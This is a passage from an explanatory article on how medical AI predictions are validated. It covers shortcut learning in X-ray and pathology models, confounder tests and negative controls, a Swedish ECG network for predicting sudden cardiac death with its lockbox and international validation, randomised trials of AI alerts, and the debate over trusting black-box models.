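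A model also doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, notes that researchers may be able to recover the scanner or the hospital from a model's internal numbers even if its predictions don't depend on them. Researchers can better test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by changing the cue, breaking its link with the answer, or recording the same tissue under different conditions.

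### External validation

*External validation* means testing a fixed model on data from places or periods not used to build it. It exposed a problem with AI for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks the same way as several published ones. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate positive from negative X-rays using any consistent difference between the two sources.

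The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A poor result elsewhere doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, because the patients or the meaning of the labels may differ. For example, some patients who test positive for COVID-19 have no sign of it on an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted only the Spanish cases in which a radiologist had noted such signs, and the drop remained. Simpler networks did no better. Networks trained on the Spanish data, with positive and negative images from the same region, also did badly elsewhere.

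External validation can also pass a bad model, because it detects only the shortcuts that fail at the new site. Suppose ten hospitals all reserve their portable machines for the sickest patients. The network that recognises only the machine would get an AUC of about 0.77 at each. Testing it at ten more such hospitals would not reveal the shortcut, which would fail only when a hospital changed its policy.

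DeGrave and colleagues found that this could happen with COVID-19. A network could identify a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections, so if men tested positive more often in both places, a COVID-19 detector could use sex and still pass. The direction of the X-ray beam was also recognisable in both collections, and both shared some differences in how patients were positioned. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, including some of the performance that survived in Spain.

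An overseer should therefore ask how the test sites differ. One hospital with different machines and different rules for using them may be more informative than ten similar ones.

### A baseline made only of confounders

Researchers can also predict the answer from the suspected confounders alone. Badgeley and colleagues did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. Their network detected fractures from the images with an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only facts about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority, reached 0.89. Adding the image to those facts did not improve the prediction.

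Cancer researchers have found a similar problem with AI that predicts genetic changes in tumours from microscope images. Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied several types of cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the AI systems were just over 80% accurate on some tasks, compared with about 75% for a prediction from tumour grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, which describes how abnormal a tumour looks, so most of that accuracy was available without the AI.

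This baseline helps show how impressive a score is, but not how the model got it, since two predictors can be equally accurate for different reasons. A low baseline is reassuring only about the confounders that somebody recorded. If the knee researchers had compared their networks with a prediction from age and weight, they might have found that the networks did better and not noticed that the clinic was a confounder.

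### Matching

To check whether a model still works without relying on a confounder, researchers can build a test set in which patients with and without the disease are matched on that confounder. Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 X-rays with fractures from their test data and used four methods to select a similar number without fractures.

| How the team chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
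|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched for age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched for body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched for the hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of patient who has a fracture and the circumstances in which such patients get X-rays, rather than the fracture itself.

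AI may still be able to detect hip fractures. When the researchers applied the same test to an Australian network developed by William Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it at high resolution, while Badgeley and colleagues had shrunk the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and had only 572 fractures to train on. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was slightly less strict. Still, an overseer who knew only that both networks "detect hip fractures" would not have known that one used a shortcut.

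The table also shows that matching on too few variables can mislead. If the team had matched only on age and sex, the most obvious choices, the network would have passed. But matching on everything is impossible, and each added variable makes suitable patients harder to find, so test sets tend to shrink and results become less certain. Matching can also slightly understate a good model's performance, because patients without fractures who have recently fallen and need an urgent X-ray may have other injuries that make their images harder to read.

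A simpler version is to score the model separately within each group. In the cancer study, a model trained to detect mutations in the BRAF gene could instead detect microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair problem that often accompanies them. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at patients who were alike on such features. The instability is real biology, but the model would mislead a doctor who needs to know about BRAF in a patient without the instability. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models can't yet replace molecular tests but could help with triage if used cautiously, which is a judgement about context of use.

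Subgroup scores are reliable only if the subgroup labels are accurate. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, by adding a simple classifier to detect collapsed lungs. The AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than the earlier network's. But another AI model had produced the drain labels for patients without collapsed lungs. The researchers inspected five X-rays labelled as having no drain and found drains in three. The gap may be small because MedCLIP relies less on drains, or because the labels didn't properly separate the two groups.

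### Negative control tests

A *negative control test* checks that the model fails when the claimed signal is absent. The beer and bean predictors were negative controls of a sort. Knees contain no information about diet, so the predictors' success showed that they were using something else in the images. Someone with a new claim about knee X-rays could also train the same kind of network to predict beer drinking and see how high an AUC shortcuts alone can produce.

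Researchers can also cover the relevant part of an image and test whether the model still predicts accurately. *Mask of Truth* reports strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays from this test, but accuracy scores showed no sign of them in glaucoma detection from eye photographs. The test can miss a confounder that lies in the same area as the disease, because covering one covers the other.

The most extreme version is to remove the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading vision-language models from 2025, which answer written questions about pictures. They gave the models the questions from six standard tests without the images or videos, and on average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. On a separate set of 200 questions about missing images, the models the team tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of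 the time on average. Such a model may therefore diagnose a disease even when the photograph has failed to upload.

The 70–80% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a medical test with five options per question, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and about 44% without them, so it kept two-thirds of its accuracy. But random guessing would score 20%, and the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

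In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test of chest X-ray interpretation. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. By the usual standard, this was superhuman performance at reading chest X-rays, but the model had never processed one and must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options. A high score on that test is therefore very weak evidence that a system can read an X-ray.

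*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests why a model may learn to ignore images. Developers train the language part of these models extensively before adding images, and people tend to ask about things that are visible in an image, so the question often hints at the answer. A model that ignores the image can then make almost as few errors in training as one that uses it, and more data of the same kind will not change that. Across ten subject areas, the images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so a good result in one area is little reason to skip the test in another.

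The wording of a negative control can also change its result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Developers often use this instruction to find questions that don't require an image, so they probably miss some.

The team then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three-quarters of the questions on three tests. Luck also explains part of this, because three models guessing independently among five options would get at least one correct answer on 49% of questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on a full microscopy test to 15.4% on its remaining questions. Guessing would score 20%, so the removal seems to have left questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say the reduced tests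 can be used to compare those three models but don't measure absolute ability.

Testing a model without the image can show that it doesn't need the image to pass, but not what it does when it has one. The test also can't show whether a model uses the right part of the image. Badgeley and colleagues' network, for example, certainly used the X-ray and would have failed without it.

### Editing the input

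Researchers can test a suspected cue by changing it and leaving the rest of the image alone. Radiographers put small markers on X-rays to show left and right, and the style of these markers differed between the sources of DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-positive and COVID-negative images. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker more common in positive cases and fell for the other.

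Any edit might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. They then moved the shoulder region to the top edge of an X-ray, where it tended to be in COVID-positive images, and the estimated odds of COVID-19 rose again. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a correlation would be, because the patient's lungs had not changed.

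Editing an image can also test for a real signal. A model that detects collapsed lungs should respond when someone adds a collapsed lung to a normal X-ray, and its estimates for unrelated diseases should stay roughly the same. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that makes such changes. When it added one disease to normal X-rays, existing AI models often gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. They might have been using a shortcut, since some diseases often occur together. But the generative model may have learned the same association and added faint signs of the second disease, in which case the other models were right to respond.

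Edited images may also look unlike any the model would be given in practice, so a large change in its prediction may not matter. And researchers can edit only the cues they have thought of. In the knee study, the network could use a different cue when the team removed the first.

### Changing how the data are collected

The surest way to find out whether a network relies on the scanner is to assign scanners at random. The invented hospital could toss a coin to choose the machine for each patient well enough to use either. Among those patients, the portable machine would no longer indicate illness, and a network that recognised only the machine would have an AUC of 0.5. Unlike matching or editing, this would break the link between illness and every cue that depends on the machine, including cues that nobody has noticed. It would not help with sex or race, which the hospital cannot assign,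 or with patients too ill to be moved.

Pathologists have an easier option, because they can put the same slide through several scanners. The tissue is identical each time, so any difference in a model's output must come from the scanning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses such matched images to make models less sensitive to differences in scanners and laboratory dyes.

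The problem is widespread in pathology *foundation models*, large networks that developers train once on many images and then adapt to different tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten of them and found that their robustness varied widely. A later test, PathoROB, which the review of foundation models describes, covered 20 models and tissue images from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped images more by centre than by biology. When researchers deliberately made the centre predict the diagnosis, models in which the centre was easier to detect tended to make more errors later. Many products may use the same foundation model, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that one shortcut can spread to all of them. Agreement between two such products would then be poor evidence that either is right.

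Forcing a model to give the same output for every hospital can also be a mistake. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, some of the difference between hospitals is real, and removing it would make the predictions worse. This problem doesn't arise when two scanners image the same slide, because the tissue is the same.

Developers can check a dataset for likely shortcuts before they train a model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, which measures how well each recorded attribute predicts the answer and how easily a model can detect that attribute in the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. In one set of images, the riskiest attributes were image height, image width and year of collection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. But the audit covers only recorded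 attributes, and it can't show whether a finished model relies on them.

Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in four sets of COVID-19 X-rays. Both were shortcuts in a popular set assembled by computer scientists, but neither was in the three sets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

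### A signal that nobody could explain

Sometimes a pattern passes most of these tests but remains unexplained. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. The networks' AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospital systems.

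The researchers looked hard for a shortcut that could explain this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks worked about equally well for men and women and across age groups, and training on images from a single hospital or one type of equipment made little difference. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases got an AUC of only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. Balancing the data may also have left fewer images to train on, which could explain some of the drop.

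Editing the images didn't locate the signal either. In most cases, a network given only one-ninth of an X-ray did almost as well as one given the whole image. Another still worked after the team had filtered out so much that radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. Even images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels gave better results than chance.

If the intended use is predicting self-reported race at similar American hospitals, the evidence suggests that this pattern isn't a shortcut. It still predicts race in new places, and the obvious confounders don't explain it. An overseer could rely on it for that purpose without knowing what it is, though few people would have a good reason to. The pattern may not extend to other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across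 institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. It attributed the race predictions to known confounders.

The same signal could be a harmful shortcut in a model meant to detect disease. Suppose doctors at the training hospitals missed more illness in Black patients and so wrongly recorded more of them as healthy. A network could then improve its score by detecting race and lowering its estimate of risk for Black patients. No test that scored the network against records with the same errors would reveal this. That includes external validation, if doctors at the other hospitals had made the same mistakes.

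Earlier research found that some chest X-ray models wrongly classify Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients. The results from Gichoya and colleagues make it plausible that those models detect race and use it when classifying patients, though the study did not show this. Developers probably could not fix the problem by removing race from the images, because the signal appears to be almost everywhere in them. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking a model's accuracy separately by race, sex and age. This requires image collections that record patients' race, and a reference standard that is equally reliable for each group.

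## What does a thorough validation look like in practice?

One recent network, trained to predict sudden cardiac death from a routine ECG, has been through most of the tests in the last section and several others. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*. Ziad Obermeyer is also one of the two researchers who proposed using AI predictions as surrogate endpoints. Cardiologists have long searched ECGs for signs of sudden death, but nothing they found predicts it well enough to guide treatment, so a doctor can't check the network's estimate by looking at the trace.

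The deaths the team wants to prevent begin with ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, two dangerous rhythms that an implanted defibrillator can detect and stop. Doctors decide who needs one mostly by *ejection fraction*, the percentage of blood in the heart's left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat, measured by ultrasound. They treat 35% or less as a warning sign. But most people who die suddenly never had the ultrasound, and most of those who did had a result above 35%. Two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low result never deliver a life-saving shock.

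The network therefore has a fairly clear intended use, which is to identify people who might benefit from a defibrillator. The team concentrated on patients under 80, because older patients have more surgical complications and are more likely to die of something else. But patients under 80 accounted for only about a quarter of the sudden deaths in the data.

### The lockbox

The team obtained all 441,614 ECGs that Region Halland, a public health system in Sweden, recorded from 2010 to 2016, except those of 12 patients who opted out. They linked the ECGs to death certificates and health records. The patients who died suddenly and those who didn't therefore came from the same health system, unlike the positive and negative X-rays used to train the COVID-19 networks.

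A death counted as sudden if the death certificate gave a cardiac or ill-defined cause and the person died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission. The network learned mainly to predict sudden death in the year after the ECG.

Before analysing anything, the researchers randomly chose 40% of the patients and set aside all their ECGs in what they called a lockbox. They trained the network on another 30%, tested it on the remaining 30% and submitted the paper. After *Nature* had provisionally accepted it, they retrained the network on all the data they had already used and tested it on the lockbox ECGs without further changes.

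An ordinary test set gives weaker protection because researchers who try many versions of a model on the same test data tend to end up with one that suits those data partly by luck. Referees' requests for more analyses add to the problem. The lockbox prevented this, but it also put the paper at risk. Obermeyer acknowledged in a letter in the *Peer Review File*, the published exchange between the referees and the team, that the lockbox results might change the editor's mind. But the AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.872, which fits with the network having trained on twice as much data.

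But if Swedish doctors often recorded strokes as cardiac deaths, the network could have learned to predict strokes, and doing so would have raised its score on the lockbox data.

The lockbox results cover 35,417 patients under 80 who had no defibrillator. Of the 2.2% of ECGs that the network rated riskiest, 7.0% came from patients who died suddenly within a year (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 9.5%). The rate was 4.6% for patients known to have a low ejection fraction. The interval is wide because only 143 patients under 80 in the whole lockbox died suddenly within a year of an ECG.

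The 2.2% comes from a rule based on six trials of defibrillators. In the median trial, 4.9% of the patients without the device died suddenly each year. The team made the high-risk group as large as possible while keeping the lower end of the confidence interval for its death rate above 4.9%. They applied this rule to the lockbox outcomes, so the group's death rate is slightly less independent than the AUC.

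A model with an AUC of 0.872 can also miss most of the deaths. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the high-risk group contains about a quarter of the ECGs that preceded a sudden death. A low ejection fraction picks out about 15% of them.

The network seems to find people whom the ultrasound misses. Among patients whose ejection fraction had been measured and was normal, those the network rated high-risk had a 6.4% annual rate of sudden death. This is better evidence than the most widely repeated figure, that ejection fraction had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk group, because fewer than a quarter of the ECGs came from patients with an ejection fraction on record.

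### Testing in the US and Taiwan

The team then ran the same network on data from two other countries without retraining it.

| Data | What the network had to predict | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish lockbox | Sudden cardiac death | 0.872 (0.843–0.899) |
| Swedish lockbox | A dangerous rhythm in the patient's records | 0.717 (0.676–0.756) |
| US health system | A dangerous rhythm in the patient's records | 0.822 (0.812–0.831) |
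| Taiwanese hospital | Cardiac arrest caused by a dangerous rhythm | 0.767 (0.706–0.823) |
| Taiwanese hospital | Cardiac arrest with another cause | 0.582 (0.529–0.636) |

The American data were 251,858 ECGs from 139,613 patients of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, stored on a different manufacturer's system. The team couldn't link these records to causes of death, so they tested instead whether the network predicted dangerous rhythms that doctors diagnosed in the following year. The network did well, which makes it unlikely that it depends on some quirk of Swedish equipment.

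One referee objected that the foreign data measured different outcomes in different kinds of patient. The referee called these validations "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. The authors added warnings but kept the results in the main text. They argued that every definition of sudden cardiac death has faults, so a network that does well on several is more convincing than one that does well on death certificates alone. This is a good argument if the definitions have different faults, as they mostly do here.

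The same referee asked why the network did better in the US than in Sweden, where it was trained. The researchers replied that American hospitals look harder for these rhythms because they are paid more when they document them. Swedish records would then miss some rhythms that the network correctly predicted. The researchers also thought that risk varies more among American patients, which makes high-risk patients easier to identify. Patients with the same predicted risk were six times more likely to have a dangerous rhythm on record in the US, which fits the first explanation. But the researchers couldn't compare how often doctors in the two countries tested for these rhythms, because Swedish records contained so few tests. If American doctors mainly monitor patients who already look ill, some of the network's score could come from predicting who gets monitored.

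The second referee asked how a hospital could choose a cut-off without knowing how risk was spread among its own patients. In response, the team applied the Swedish cut-off unchanged to American ECGs. In the published version it flags 3.4% of them, and doctors recorded a dangerous rhythm within a year for 25.7% of those flagged, compared with 3.8% of all ECGs. The version the referees saw was trained on half as much data, and its Swedish cut-off flagged 22.6% of American ECGs. Retraining by the same method therefore cut the share flagged by a factor of more than six, but an overseer who looked only at the AUC would have seen just a rise from 0.792 to 0.822.

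### The negative control

The Taiwanese dataset is much smaller, but its labels are more reliable. Research staff at National Taiwan University Hospital investigated 257 cardiac arrests among emergency patients under 80, using medical records and interviews with families and ambulance crews. They attributed 96 arrests to a dangerous rhythm and the rest to other causes, such as lung or brain disease. The team took each patient's last ECG recorded at least two days before the emergency visit, typically about a year earlier, and compared these with ECGs from 4,011 other emergency patients.

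This allowed a negative control test. A network that had learned to recognise frail or generally ill people would predict both kinds of arrest, while one that had learned something about dangerous rhythms should predict only the arrests caused by them. The AUC was 0.767 for those arrests and 0.582 for the others, a difference far too large to be chance.

The network has some ability to predict arrests that it shouldn't be able to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues write that 0.582 "approaches random guessing", but the confidence interval starts at 0.529, which is still better than guessing. The staff may have misclassified a few arrests, or the network may partly detect general ill health.

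The referee who disliked the foreign data pointed out that people who visit one emergency department differ greatly from the population of a whole Swedish region, and the team agreed. The hospital's records can't be used to estimate what share of high-risk people will have an arrest, because the researchers chose how many comparison patients to include and the records omit people who died before reaching the hospital. These problems affect the negative control less, because both kinds of arrest patient came through the same emergency department and the team compared them with the same people.

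The second referee had found a worrying pattern in the Swedish data. Among the highest-risk patients, sudden deaths rose steeply but diagnosed rhythms did not. This would happen if the network were predicting deaths that a defibrillator could not prevent. The authors answered that a patient who dies suddenly never gets a diagnosis. In a simulation, they showed that the pattern would also appear if doctors tested the riskiest tenth of patients about 10% less often. Their explanation is therefore possible, but the simulation can't confirm it.

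### Patients who already had defibrillators

The team next tested whether defibrillators appeared to save the people whom the network rated high-risk, using patients in the lockbox who already had one. They used a regression to estimate the expected rate of sudden death among high-risk patients with defibrillators, adding the separate effects of a high-risk ECG and of having a defibrillator. The expected rate was 6.65% a year, and the actual rate was 3.62 percentage points lower, a reduction of 54.4%.

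Doctors did not assign these defibrillators at random, and may have given them to patients who differed in ways the records don't show. The paper includes a clearer warning about this, which one of the referees requested. It also tests the method on a question with a known answer, by repeating the calculation for patients with a low ejection fraction. The result was a 67.5% reduction in sudden deaths, within the range of 50% to 88% found in randomised trials. This check is sensible, and few studies of this kind include anything like it. But doctors choose patients with a low ejection fraction according to guidelines, while the high-risk patients with a normal one must have received their defibrillators for other reasons, so the bias may differ between the groups.

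The figures for deaths from all causes suggest that the bias is large. High-risk patients with defibrillators had a death rate 12.6 points below the expected 32.4%. But a defibrillator only stops dangerous rhythms, and the expected rate of sudden cardiac death was 6.65%. Even if the devices had prevented all of those deaths, the overall rate would have fallen by only 6.65 points. Death certificates may have listed some rhythm deaths under other causes, as the paper's interpretation seems to require. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that doctors don't usually implant a defibrillator in someone they expect to die soon of something else.

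In the same regression, patients of average age without a defibrillator who had a high-risk ECG had about a 7% chance of sudden cardiac death within a year and about a 36% chance of death from any cause. About four in five of those deaths were therefore not sudden cardiac deaths, and a defibrillator would be of little use to a patient who died of something else, such as cancer. The network is still better at predicting sudden death than death in general, since a high-risk ECG multiplies the risk of sudden cardiac death by about 15 and the risk of death from any cause by about 7.

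### A wave that doctors can look for

To find out what the network had detected, the team also trained a second network to generate realistic heartbeats. They gave it a real heartbeat from a low-risk patient and changed the beat in small steps, each time in the direction that raised the first network's estimate of risk. They did this for 56 heartbeats, with up to 2,000 steps for each. The original and altered traces differ mainly in the features that raise the first network's risk estimate.

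Some of the differences were familiar signs of heart disease, but one was new, as far as the authors know. It appears in aVL, one of the 12 angles, or leads, from which an ECG records the heart. In this lead, the main spike of a low-risk heartbeat ends in a sharp dip below the baseline, while in the high-risk version the spike slopes away gradually without the dip.

A person can see this slurred wave on an ordinary ECG, and a simple formula can measure it without the network. The team's formula uses the size of the voltage changes between the top of the spike and its end. Smaller changes were associated with more sudden deaths in Sweden and more dangerous rhythms in the US, even after the team adjusted for standard ECG measurements. The association in the Taiwanese data was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

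A referee asked how much of the network's performance came from aVL. In the version under review, each measurement of the slurred wave had an AUC of about 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the whole network, and the same measurements in most other leads did about as well. Networks trained on any single lead reached between 0.78 and 0.82. The slurred wave is therefore a real but weak predictor, and most of what the network uses is still unexplained. These results, like the generated heartbeats, come from the earlier data, not the lockbox.

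Obermeyer and colleagues suspect that the wave reflects fibrosis, fine scarring that scatters the electrical signal as it crosses the heart. Among the few patients who had heart MRI scans, reviewers who didn't know the network's ratings found faint, widespread signs of scarring more often in those the network had rated in the riskiest tenth. They call this explanation speculative, and only biopsies could confirm it.

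Other teams can look for the wave in their own ECGs, but they can't test the network because its developers have not released its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. A referee complained that this made the work hard to reproduce. The developers said they would prefer to release the weights but were unsure how European privacy law would apply. So far, all the evidence for the network comes from the people who built it. Obermeyer is also chief science officer of Dandelion Health, which supplied the American data, according to the disclosures in *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, a presentation by Obermeyer and Gossen.

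### Why an accurate prediction may not help

A network that perfectly predicted who would die of an untreatable disease would have an AUC of 1 but would not save anyone. A prediction improves health only if someone acts on it and the action works better for the people the prediction selects than whatever they would have received otherwise.

Two recent trials show how a good risk marker can fail this test. CMR GUIDE enrolled about 350 people whose MRI scans showed scarring in the heart, a known risk factor for sudden death. Their ejection fractions, between 36% and 50%, were too high to qualify for a defibrillator by the usual rule. Half were assigned a defibrillator and half an implant that only records the heart's rhythm. After a median of 6.3 years, the defibrillators had not significantly reduced sudden deaths and serious rhythm disturbances, according to the American College of Cardiology's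 *CMR GUIDE* (ACC, 2026). The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2026) noted that younger patients appeared to benefit, but the trial was small, so this subgroup result is weak evidence and a moderate benefit overall can't be ruled out.

The second trial, REFINE-ICD, is more relevant to the new network because it selected patients partly by their ECGs. The patients had survived a heart attack and had a moderately weakened heart and abnormal ECG markers, which earlier studies had linked to a high risk of death. ESC (2025) reported that defibrillators did not lower their death rate.

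The benefit of a preventive defibrillator may also be shrinking for patients who do qualify under the usual rule. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Defibrillatoren nach Herzinfarkt* (2026) describes research on people with a low ejection fraction after a heart attack, in whom the survival advantage fell steadily between 1995 and 2014. The researchers think it has probably now disappeared. This matters for the Swedish network because its cut-off is based on the assumption that a risk high enough to justify a defibrillator in past trials is high enough today.

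Obermeyer and colleagues say that a randomised trial in high-risk patients will be crucial, but nobody has reported one yet. In their next study, high-risk patients, and some low-risk ones for comparison, will wear an ECG recorder for two to four weeks to check for dangerous heart rhythms. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that this study is under way. The study will test the prediction on new patients, but it won't show whether treating them helps.

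For now, the safest use is probably to choose patients for more tests. "You don't have to believe the AI at all," Obermeyer told Scientific American in *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. He advised against getting a defibrillator just because of a high-risk ECG. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiac arrest specialist who wasn't involved, told the magazine that doctors need much more research before they can use such findings to choose patients for preventive defibrillators. In their presentation, Obermeyer and Gossen also suggest a more ambitious use, tracking how a patient's score changes after the patient starts a drug. That would make the score a surrogate endpoint, but none of the tests so far shows that lowering the score lowers the risk.

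### Trials in which doctors received the predictions

A few randomised trials have tested what happens when doctors receive other AI predictions from ECGs. The first was EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021. Its network estimated whether a patient had a low ejection fraction, which an ultrasound can confirm. The 120 primary care teams in the trial, with 22,641 patients, were randomly assigned to receive the network's results or provide usual care. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the results, compared with 1.6% under usual care. That is one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small.

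The two groups had about the same number of ultrasounds, so the gain seems to have come from choosing better who got one. But EAGLE tested the network together with email reminders. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that after a positive result, the doctor got an email suggesting an ultrasound, and more emails followed if the doctor neither ordered one nor explained why not. A hospital that installed the same network without the reminders might get a smaller benefit.

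*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial in hospital inpatients. The alerts again led to more diagnoses, this time because doctors on non-cardiology wards called in cardiologists more often for high-risk patients and the ultrasounds that followed found more disease, according to the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. The review adds that neither trial was designed to show whether patients ended up healthier. Some of the extra patients diagnosed may have gained nothing from it.

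Lin and colleagues went further by counting deaths in a 2024 trial in Taiwan, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, which involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. A neural network used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying, and doctors in the intervention group got a warning when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99. The upper end is close to 1, so the result needs repeating, but it is direct evidence that acting on such predictions can save lives.

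Nobody can tell which patients the warnings saved, but the trial only had to compare death rates in two large groups. An overseer can therefore test whether relying on a system's predictions does more good than harm without checking whether any particular prediction was right. The result applies to the network, the wording of the warning and the doctors' response together, and it could change if any of these did.

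Retraining is the most frequent such change, and a new trial for every version would be too slow and expensive. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing part of the old trial. Researchers run the new version on the old trial's patients and keep the results for those whom both versions rate high-risk, so the new trial has to recruit mainly people whom only the new version rates high-risk. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, this cut the number of new participants by 46.6%.

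The method assumes that the patients, the treatment and the doctors' willingness to follow the advice have not changed between trials. It also depends on how closely the two versions agree, which may be less than their developers expect. Nercessian and colleagues compared two networks trained to predict the same heart problems from ECGs. Only 49.6% of the patients that the newer network ranked in the riskiest 5% were also in the older network's riskiest 5%. A trial of the older network would therefore have given no direct evidence about treating the other half.

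## Does an explanation make the prediction checkable?

The Swedish ECG network had already predicted sudden deaths among patients it had not trained on, but the team that built it still worked to find out what the network had detected. Some philosophers would call that step useful but optional. Some computer scientists think decisions this serious shouldn't rely on models that need explaining afterwards.

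### Is a good record enough?

A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow, even if they can read every number in it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend trusting such models using *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. On this view, if an AI system's chemotherapy doses have nearly always been right, doctors are justified in believing that the next one is right, even though nobody can trace how the system calculated it. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known answers, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, the past success of the methods used to build it, and expert judgement.

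The best argument for this view is that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trusting a theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. If doctors choose a less accurate model because they can follow its reasoning, they will miss more diagnoses, and the reasoning may be wrong anyway.

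*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should instead build models that people can understand from the start. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. This was because hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and correct it.

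Defenders of black boxes reply that the prediction was correct for patients who got the usual care, and that using it for a different purpose would have been the mistake. A precise context of use would have ruled out that purpose, but only if whoever wrote it had thought of the problem. The accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, because the test records contained the same pattern. Being able to read a model is therefore an advantage when it uses facts that already have names, such as age and asthma.

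It is less clear that this helps with a photograph or an ECG. Delavari and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to predict sex from photographs of retinas with BagNet, a type of network designed to be interpretable. Most of the evidence for "male" came from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and most of the evidence for "female" came from the macula, the central area of the retina. But the developers still couldn't say how those areas differed between men and women.

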